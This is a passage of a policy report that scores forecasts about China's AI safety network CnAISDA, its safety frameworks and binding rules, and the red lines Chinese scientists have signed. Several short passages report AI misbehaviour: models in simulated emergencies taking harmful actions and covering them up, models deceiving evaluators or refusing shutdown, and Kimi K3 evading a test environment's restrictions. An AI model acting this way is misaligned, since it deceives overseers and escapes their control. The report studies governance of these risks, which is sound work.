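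Most entries in MIRI's memo of promising signals, such as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025, belong in the top two rows of the table. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University concedes that such evidence is weak. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, she writes that from Washington's side a pledge without outside verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be".

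Ranking evidence in this order is a rule of thumb that works only when all the evidence concerns the same risk. For example, a binding rule on labelling AI-generated videos is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than a modest budget for studying that risk. Rules also need enforcement, so the China Media Project wants outsiders to measure Beijing's promises against safety failures that anyone can observe.

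### Four traps

Even with good evidence, there are four ways to get the score wrong.

Hindsight is the most obvious danger. It can distort the probabilities as easily as it can distort the criteria added to the table of predictions. Once we know that an institute exists, we may be tempted to say that every explanation predicted one. When Zlotnick's colleagues replayed old crises, his remedy was to use the assessments of the evidence that analysts had made at the time.

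Analysts can also easily count one decision many times. Suppose each official speech on AI safety has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten independent speeches would turn even odds into about 6 to 1. But Chinese officials repeat the leadership's line, and if all ten speeches follow from one decision to adopt that line, the odds should rise only to about 1.2 to 1. The worked example has a similar flaw, because it multiplies its two ratios as if the events were independent. An institute that tests models could help regulators write a binding test. If such an institute already exists, the lack of a binding rule is more surprising under the partnership view, and the figure of 0.5 is too high.

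The third trap is to infer Beijing's motives from events that Washington helped to shape. Washington can block any joint outcome, such as a treaty. If it would refuse any treaty that limited AI, the probability of no treaty is 1 under every account of Chinese motives. The likelihood ratio is then also 1, so the lack of a treaty doesn't favor any account over another. Even a Chinese refusal can be misread. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that some Chinese observers think the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small, to hold others back. Officials who believed that might reject a sensible proposal even if they feared AI.

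The same problem arises when American actions change what Beijing does, because its later behavior then doesn't reveal what it wanted beforehand. Zlotnick discusses President Kennedy's warnings against placing missiles in Cuba, which mattered mainly because they might influence Soviet policy. Similarly, if China becomes less cooperative after the US restriction on remote access to chips in November 2026, the restriction may be the reason.

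The last problem is vague wording, since none of the twelve predictions includes a probability. A standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no forecast is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If "likely" meant 55 per cent, a correct forecast would score 0.20, and if it meant 90 per cent, it would score 0.01. We cannot fairly rank these forecasters by accuracy, because we would have to choose the probabilities ourselves and our choices would largely decide the result. We can still judge whether each event happened.

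### The scoring procedure

The same steps apply to all twelve predictions, whichever side made them.

1. Take the criterion from the table of predictions and leave it unchanged. If a slightly looser or stricter reading would give a different verdict, say so.
2. Compare it with what happened by 4 December 2026, or by the prediction's own deadline. Prefer official texts and first-hand accounts to press reports about them.
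3. Give one of the four verdicts.
4. State what Beijing chose and what Washington chose. If either could have prevented the outcome alone, look for evidence of which one did.
5. Ask how likely the outcome was under the partnership view, the bargaining explanation and the growth-first account. Note which of them it favours and how strongly, using the ranking of evidence, and treat linked events as one.
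6. Say whether the outcome bears on the modest, middle or demanding version of the partnership view.

The verdicts have fixed meanings:

- **Came true:** the evidence meets the whole criterion.
- **Came true in part:** the evidence meets some of the criterion, and it is clear which part is missing.
- **Did not come true:** the time has run out and the evidence does not meet the criterion.
- **Cannot yet be judged:** the occasion for the test has not arisen, or the public record does not show what happened. For example, nobody can judge who attended a meeting that has not taken place.

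For a prediction without a deadline, "did not come true" means only that the event had not happened by 4 December 2026. Singer and his colleagues wrote that CnAISDA "could eventually" lead to more government machinery, and that may still happen.

Predictions that nothing will happen have an advantage under these rules. Zlotnick observed that things are usually much the same a week later, so a forecast of no change is right most of the time. Two of the twelve predictions are of this kind. McGuire claims that the only military use of AI the two governments will limit is in nuclear weapons, and he and Sheehan both forecast that China will accept no binding, verifiable limit on its AI development. If these predictions hold, McGuire and Sheehan deserve less credit than someone who correctly predicted a new Chinese law, and a single agreement could later prove either prediction wrong.

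## Did China build AI safety institutions?

China has built a network, CnAISDA, that represents it abroad on AI safety, and some of its members test advanced models for catastrophic risks. No public document gives any of them the duty or the power to test Chinese models for those risks before release. This matters for two of the twelve predictions. Sheehan's indicator was a state-backed testing body with a mandate, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest suggested that CnAISDA might lead to government monitoring of Chinese developers.

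### How CnAISDA came about

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China had no obvious equivalent for foreign officials to talk to. In IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (October 2024), Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work and suggested different partners for evaluations, standards and diplomacy. Their candidates included Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

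Several Chinese groups wanted to become China's national AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to a conference in June 2024, where Chinese panellists welcomed a national institute after Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised AI safety. A month later the Party called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a hint that an institute was coming. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a United Nations audience a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months then passed without an official announcement.

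The network finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

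According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), CnAISDA's website gave its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world".

Sheehan had thought that rivalry between agencies might prevent a new institute. Instead, it seems to have led China to form a coalition, which spared the government from choosing among rivals but left the network's relationship with the state vague. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the network's main public champion, wrote that it was "established with government support". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed the backing in public, AI Frontiers reported, but the exact relationship remained unclear.

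The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris called for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. In its stated aims, China's network was therefore closer to the original purpose of AI safety institutes than some of its democratic counterparts.

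### Two summers in Shanghai

CnAISDA made its first big appearance in China at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It hosted several well-attended panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed subjects such as technical verification and the risks of AI agents. It also reissued a slightly expanded version of the companies' December 2024 safety commitments, though DeepSeek did not join this second round.

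Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously China's top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety at this conference, and whether concrete commitments followed. The leaders' main initiative, Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, was mostly about spreading the technology. The reissued company commitments remained voluntary. By that standard, CnAISDA had little reason to claim influence.

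At the next conference, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and India, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026). Andrew Yao named misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models.

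The institute's report also says CnAISDA will continue to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", which goes further than the network's website did in 2025. But the research speakers presented that evening came from member institutions. The role of AI safety research institutions was still a topic for discussion 17 months after CnAISDA's launch.

### How it compares with the British and American institutes

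The clearest difference is in resources. Singer and colleagues put the British institute's annual budget at £50 million (about $68 million) and its full-time staff at more than 100. In the autumn of 2025, CnAISDA still had no budget or full-time staff of its own, and it uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. No later figures for its budget or staff are public.

Cost can hardly be the reason. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) values China's core AI industries at about $175 billion in 2025. The British institute costs the equivalent of about 0.04 per cent of that.

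Access to models is another difference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, evaluate their advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that a US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can assess their cyber capabilities. There is no public record of a comparable agreement between CnAISDA and a Chinese developer, or of any model evaluation that the network carried out itself.

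The American institute does not have much more legal power. CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Two months later officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where power lies with people who cannot test frontier models rather than with those who understand them. In July it judged that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

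The lack of a legal mandate is therefore weak evidence that Beijing takes the risk less seriously than Washington does. The lack of staff and budget is better evidence, because Beijing could have provided both without slowing any Chinese company.

### Who tests Chinese models

Shanghai AI Lab has gone furthest. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models against it. Until then, according to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had done little testing of models for strategic deception or for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lab ran its tests with Inspect, evaluation software made by the British institute. At the CnAISDA evening in 2026, one of its researchers presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model".

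These tests are the best evidence of concern in any Chinese institution covered here, because they publicly document Chinese models' dangerous capabilities. But the lab began working on such risks before CnAISDA existed. SALAD-Bench, its earlier set of test questions, included requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. IAPS also notes that the lab's main purpose is to support Chinese industry and produce technical breakthroughs.

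Researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute have studied loss of control, the danger that Western advocates of cooperation fear most. In a March 2025 paper, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, they placed 12 leading language models in simulated emergencies such as wars and pandemics and ran 14,400 trials. Many models chose harmful actions without malicious instructions and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning often posed a greater risk. The simulations cannot show how often deployed systems would behave this way. Xu Wei, one of the senior researchers, spoke about safety benchmarks at the 2026 CnAISDA evening.

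The industry ministry's two bodies have less safety work to show. CAICT tests models on a platform called Fangsheng, mainly for problems such as gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own. CCID had little connection with AI before it joined CnAISDA. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests against safety interests.

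The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Yi Zeng directs, opened in September 2024 and works much like a safety institute for the city of Beijing. It is not a founding member of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues believe that it evaluates Chinese models, but its main publication of late 2025 was about diplomacy. Zeng and a Cambridge researcher led the report for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. It proposed a global system for AI safety centred on the United Nations, and its contributors came from organisations including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT. The report also reflects Beijing's bargaining position by criticising export controls and "technological blockades" as obstacles to cooperation.

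### Links with foreign institutes

The US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not one of the network's ten members, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina could not establish why China was not a member. Beijing may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded governments, or Chinese officials may have feared that they would announce an institute and still not be invited.

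CnAISDA gave China a body that could join the network of AI safety institutes. There has been no public announcement since that it has joined or taken part in the network's joint tests. American policy made both less likely. In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the United States put BAAI, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it makes foreign researchers wary of technical work with BAAI. According to Geopolitechs, members of the Chinese delegation in Paris already saw the network as an American effort to set common testing rules without them. Either side could have kept China out, so its absence is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted.

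Smaller links exist, mostly outside CnAISDA. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Such visits help researchers understand each other, but Concordia AI cannot commit the Chinese government to anything.

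### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing gave far more political support to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang proposed it in a speech in July 2025, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing of its founding agreement a year later. The agreement had 29 original signatories and 38 by August 2026. In November China became the first signatory to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The single year between proposal and signing shows that Beijing can build an institution quickly when it wants to.

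WAICO, however, is not a safety institute. Sytnik describes its treaty in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The treaty covers only civilian AI and sets up a secretariat and a council in which each member has one vote. Safety is among its aims, and WAICO intends to help coordinate rules and standards, but the treaty does not provide for a permanent, independent body of technical experts. It also sets no limit on the share of funding that may come from one donor.

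Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, from the July conference, describes WAICO's aim as supporting countries of the Global South "in accelerating AI development". Its members want similar support. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and for a department of AI ethics, at what it calls the organisation's first summit.

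No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* warns Western readers not to dismiss it as theatre, because it could influence how countries use AI even though it has no formal authority. Washington evidently takes it seriously. Sytnik reports that American officials drafted a warning to members of Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance, that they could lose their place if they also joined the Chinese system, as Kazakhstan has.

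Some of this may change, since WAICO is new. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) points out that little is known about how it will work. Its present design is what we would expect from a government seeking influence over global rules. A government afraid of losing control of AI might also have founded WAICO, but it would probably have wanted someone in the organization who could assess that danger.

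### Real experts, uncertain influence

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA raised the standing of people sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. Yao told the 2024 Shanghai conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms on human control of AI. If they are right, the network could matter a good deal even without a budget, because it gives such people access and prestige.

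Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, gave a less favorable account. It described CnAISDA as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and considered it unlikely to test models in the short term. CnAISDA's founders seem to have had a foreign audience in mind. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in Chinese, and Fu Ying announced it in an English-language newspaper article. But Chinese state media covered the launch extensively, which suggests that it wasn't meant only for foreigners.

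Singer and colleagues, like the sceptics, see CnAISDA as mainly a diplomatic body, but they hope its experts can turn government backing into policy at home. In support, they cited a Politburo study session of April 2025, whose official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Fifteen months later, the chair's statement in Shanghai called for the same three things in nearly the same words, as systems still to be developed. China's leaders may now be voicing the experts' concerns, but this has not yet led to a public institution.

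So far the sceptics have been right about what CnAISDA does. They say less about the people in it, whose research suggests that they are not only trying to impress foreigners.

### The verdict on predictions 1 and 2

Sheehan's prediction **came true in part**. Shanghai AI Lab is state-backed and tests frontier models for catastrophic risks, but no public mandate requires it to do so. Calling the prediction true without a mandate would be generous, because Sheehan knew in August 2024 that state-linked labs were already testing models. He was looking for new institutions or new powers, and China has created a new institution, though it has no visible powers.

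The prediction by Singer and colleagues **did not come true** by 4 December 2026. CnAISDA does not appear to monitor or test Chinese models, and no government unit that does so is known to have grown out of it. The verdict would change if its members' tests counted as its own. This report does not count them, because some members were testing before they joined and there is no sign that they now test on CnAISDA's behalf.

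The Chinese government is responsible for both results. The US government helped keep China away from foreign institutes, but it could not have stopped the Chinese government from hiring evaluators.

CnAISDA's design counts moderately against the middle version of the partnership view. A government worried enough to accept costly safeguards would probably have paid for a small testing team within twenty-two months of the launch. The evidence is only moderate because the government might instead have decided that Shanghai AI Lab was enough. The bargaining explanation and the growth-first account both predict almost exactly this kind of body, one that represents China abroad and requires nothing of Chinese companies. The lack of staff, budget and testing duties all follow from one decision about what CnAISDA was for, so they count as one piece of evidence.

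Shanghai AI Lab's published tests are weak evidence the other way. They show that a state-backed lab was free to study catastrophic risks and publish what it found about Chinese models. The record mildly supports the modest version, since foreign institutes now have someone in China to talk to, and some of the people they would meet have run the tests themselves.

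## Did Beijing turn its stated concern into rules that bind developers?

Beijing has turned only a small part of its stated concern into binding rules. A Chinese company must clear a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it. But no published rule requires the company to check first whether the model might escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Chinese officials and standards experts have described such dangers in writing since 2024, mostly in documents that developers can legally ignore.

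### What the leadership asked for

The Party's July 2024 plenum called for AI safety oversight without saying what developers should have to do. Xi went a little further at the Politburo study session of 25 April 2025, where, according to the official summary, he called for faster work on laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines for AI, as well as on monitoring and emergency systems. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan contain nearly the same list. In the July 2026 keynote that MIRI quotes, Xi again asked for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Two months later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China was making "continued efforts to improve laws and regulations, policies, application norms, ethics and rules", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance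 Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

These statements use nearly the same wording, so they count as one piece of evidence. The leadership evidently wants more AI law, but none of the statements names a danger that developers must test for.

### The 2024 framework

Standards experts moved faster than lawmakers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out less than two months after the plenum. It contains the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an official Chinese safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The scenario, listed last among the risks, is that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans".

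A table at the end of the document matches each risk with technical countermeasures. Its only countermeasure for loss of control is to have emergency management and control measures for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. The guidelines advise developers to run regular safety tests and write up the results, but don't mention testing for self-replication or power-seeking. The advice on weapons is more concrete. Training sets should exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and the industry should get better at tracing what people use its systems for.

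In the first version, TC260 proposed that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, and require safety protection from design through to maintenance. This would have been an important rule for frontier models, but no public safety register of this kind has followed.

The document also uses a broad concept of safety. It lists foreign export restrictions on chips, software and tools as a supply-chain risk, and one of its principles is "Prioritize the innovative development of AI".

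### What Framework 2.0 added

TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, released the second version on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer found that its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, along with leading laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. Some of the companies that future rules would bind therefore helped write it.

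Loss of control is much more prominent in this version. Preventing it became one of the governance principles, and it comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes a passage about sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote in a commentary on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

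Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. It says that a flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. In response, it recommends only that developers and others strengthen their assessment of how flaws spread. That would not stop a laboratory from publishing the weights of a model that could help with biological weapons.

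Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the framework's advice to developers contains more than 30 measures, organized by stage of a system's life. Developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model during development, check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keep logs and watermark output once the system is running. The framework also proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five grades, from low to "extremely serious". The framework places no legal duty on developers to act, even if their system reaches the top grade.

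The framework is a "technical document" of the standards committee, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the official announcement, so it has no legal force.

The framework is still better evidence of concern than a speech at a foreign summit. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience was domestic, because the regulator released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to bring Chinese companies, regulators and laboratories together to classify risks in such detail.

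### The third version

TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator among its drafters. The Foreign Ministry described version 3.0's contents as recommendations.

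AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, get far more attention this time. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, compares their treatment to managing staff. Each agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs. A person should approve its high-risk actions, and its operator should cancel its credentials when it is retired. The text also discusses real cases in which models deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

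These are sensible precautions against losing control of an agent, and they are more practical than a warning about AI becoming self-aware. But other parts of version 3.0 fit the bargaining explanation. According to OhmyNews, the document still lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, and its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides.

### The rules developers must follow

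The table lists the main measures outside the framework. All are binding except the agent guidelines, although the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI creates no specific duty for developers.

| Measure | Date | What it means for a developer | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Assess a public service and file it with the regulator before launch | Political and other illegal content |
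| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Mark AI-generated material | Deception |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | No specific duty | AI development, ethics and risk monitoring |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | Security, including "operational loss of control" |
| Rules on human-like AI services | In force 15 July 2026 | Protect users, especially minors, from dependence and self-harm | Mental health, minors and content |
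| Interim export registration | In force 16 October 2026 | Register covered technology before transferring it abroad | Misuse and control of know-how |

The generative AI measures have the most power to keep a model off the market. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until regulators approved it at the end of August. Under TC260's 2024 requirements for the accompanying content tests, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the developer's question bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The tests cover 31 risks, including terrorism, but there is no separate test of whether a model can design a pathogen, find new software flaws or evade its operators.

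The measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because developers could first lose control of a system inside a laboratory, before any public launch.

The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added its first article on AI. The article commits the state to support research, data resources and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. It does not require developers to test anything, though regulators could base a testing rule on it.

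The rules on human-like services cover AI companions and similar products. In the December 2025 draft, the internet regulator proposed requiring providers to remind users that they are talking to AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours. If a user threatened suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation. These duties cost companies money, but they do not address catastrophic risk.

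The agent guidelines, which the internet regulator issued jointly with other bodies, come closer. The Straits Times reports that they say users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. But outside assessment is optional under China's standards, and the newspaper mentions no test that an agent must pass before release. In July TC260 added security guidance for organisations that deploy or use agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*). The word "operational" in the May guidelines also suggests a worry about problems such as agents deleting files or spending money without permission, which is narrower than a worry about a system seeking power.

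### The new export controls

The October 2026 measure is the most interesting case because it could require China to give something up. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the licensing rules as still a draft, but the requirement to register transfers in the meantime took effect at once. That requirement, which no earlier revision of the list included, applies when a company sells or licenses a covered technology abroad or hands control of it to a foreign owner.

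The proposed export curbs would cover the core technology of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data". Models that rank among the world's top 10 on measures such as performance, usage or safety would also qualify, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

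Several details of the draft suggest other aims. It singles out models that score well on safety, which a rule to keep valuable know-how in China might do but a rule against dangerous models probably would not. It also covers work on China's minority languages. ChinaTalk writes that in recent years the list has mainly covered technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and other exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. Beijing would therefore keep most of the influence it gains from open models, and Chinese developers could continue publishing models that anyone can misuse.

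The registration requirement resembles the threshold-based register that TC260 proposed in 2024, but it gives officials information about where a model is going, not about its capabilities.

### Could these rules stop a dangerous model?

A rule on catastrophic risk would have to make developers test models for loss of control, or for biological or cyber danger, before release, and let regulators block any model that failed. None of the measures above does both, and there is no public record of a Chinese regulator delaying or refusing a release because of such a danger. Regulators could have acted in private, but developers would then have had no published standard to meet.

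British testers found one of these dangers in a leading Chinese model. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a testing environment at the British AI Security Institute. As far as is known, Chinese regulators neither required a test for that behaviour nor took any action afterwards.

American federal law is no stricter. OhmyNews notes that the United States has no single set of federal rules, so it relies on state laws and companies' own policies. But Beijing already makes developers of public chatbots pass tests before launch. It could easily add questions about biological weapons to those tests, and Shanghai AI Lab has shown that Chinese researchers know how to run more demanding ones. Beijing has a better excuse for not requiring a loss-of-control test, since Sheehan and Singer describe the measurement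 of AI risks as immature everywhere.

### Will the soft standards harden?

The best reply to this finding is that Chinese regulators often begin with non-binding standards and make parts of them binding later. For example, TC260 recommended labelling in its first framework, and labelling rules later became binding. Framework 2.0 warned that people might become emotionally dependent on human-like AI, and binding rules on such services took effect ten months later.

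These cases are less impressive than they look. The internet regulator published its draft labelling rules five days after the first framework, so it must already have been working on them, and the framework announced the rules but did not cause them. The speed of regulation also varies by subject. Loss of control and weapons misuse have been in the framework since the first version, 27 months before December 2026, but neither has led to a mandatory test. The risks that were regulated sooner already had strong backing from censors, child protection officials or the police, and the new rules did little to slow the development of more powerful models.

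In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on six risks from AI. According to HK01's summary, *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he listed political security first and cyberattacks second, with Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Loss of control was not one of the six. A mandatory cyber test may therefore have more powerful supporters than a test for loss of control.

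More rules may be coming. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, said at the United Nations in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, described plans for safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, partly in response to fears that AI could escape human control. The reports gave no timetable. If the standards include a mandatory test, the case for the partnership view will be much stronger.

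### The verdict on predictions 3 and 5

Sheehan and Singer's forecast that China would soon turn Framework 2.0 into binding rules **came true in part**. The rules on human-like services made one of the framework's concerns binding, but no mandatory rules cover weapons misuse or loss of control. The agent guidelines set no test or threshold that a developer could fail, so it seems too generous to count them as mandatory, which would make the forecast true.

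Colville's prediction that political control would come first also **partly came true**. The rules on human-like services were the next binding ones to deal with AI risks in any detail, and the draft's list of banned content began with threats to national security and national honour. That order supports his prediction, but the new duties mostly protect vulnerable users.

Both results were Beijing's choice, since Washington has no say over what Chinese regulators require at home. They fit the growth-first account best, because Beijing made rules binding where they put little burden on frontier developers. The bargaining explanation fits the complaints about export controls well, but it has more trouble explaining three versions of a framework aimed mainly at Chinese readers.

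China's failure to make such tests compulsory is only weak evidence against the middle version of the partnership view. That version expects China to act only if others do, and the US government has not made them compulsory either. The lack of a requirement also largely reflects the same decision as CnAISDA's lack of a testing mandate, so it adds little evidence beyond that.

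## Did China accept red lines?

The Chinese government has accepted one red line on AI: a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It may have accepted another in November 2026, covering other major military operations, but only the American side has described it. Beijing has accepted no red line on what a model may be able to do, or on how fast developers may make models more powerful. Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government, but their signatures don't bind it.

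### What the scientists signed

The most detailed red lines signed by Chinese experts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the nonprofit FAR.AI, held the second meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Its partner, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), was BAAI, the state-backed laboratory that later helped found CnAISDA. Twenty-four experts signed the resulting statement. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, lists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, BAAI's leaders, Hinton, Bengio and British government officials among the signatories.

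IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and a report by Silicon UK set out the five lines:

- A system should not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people expressly approve and help.
- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction".
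- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- No system should be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

Each line describes something a system must never do or be able to do, which makes the list far more specific than any Chinese official's speech. But "unduly" and "substantially" don't set a threshold, which is the hardest part. A good textbook also helps someone design a weapon a little, so a regulator would have to decide how much help is too much. The line on self-improvement also has a large exception, since a laboratory could let an AI system design its own successor as long as people approved and took part.

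The philosopher Toby Ord attended the meeting and found "remarkable agreement" about the red lines, Silicon UK reported. Chinese officials also attended, which a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described as tacit official endorsement. That interpretation is plausible because a state-backed laboratory co-hosted the meeting, but officials can attend without promising anything. Fu Ying, the best-known Chinese diplomat to sign, had already left the Foreign Ministry.

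The scientists met again in Venice later in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they called AI safety a "global public good" in Venice and focused in Shanghai on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many of the same people made these statements, so the statements count as one piece of evidence.

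In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms", as CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reported. MIRI notes that the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng had signed a more drastic appeal two years earlier, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Some prominent Chinese scientists have therefore publicly supported limits on AI development itself.

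The Chinese government has recognized self-copying and power-seeking as dangers but has not prohibited them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 lists both as risks for developers to manage.

### What the government signed at summits

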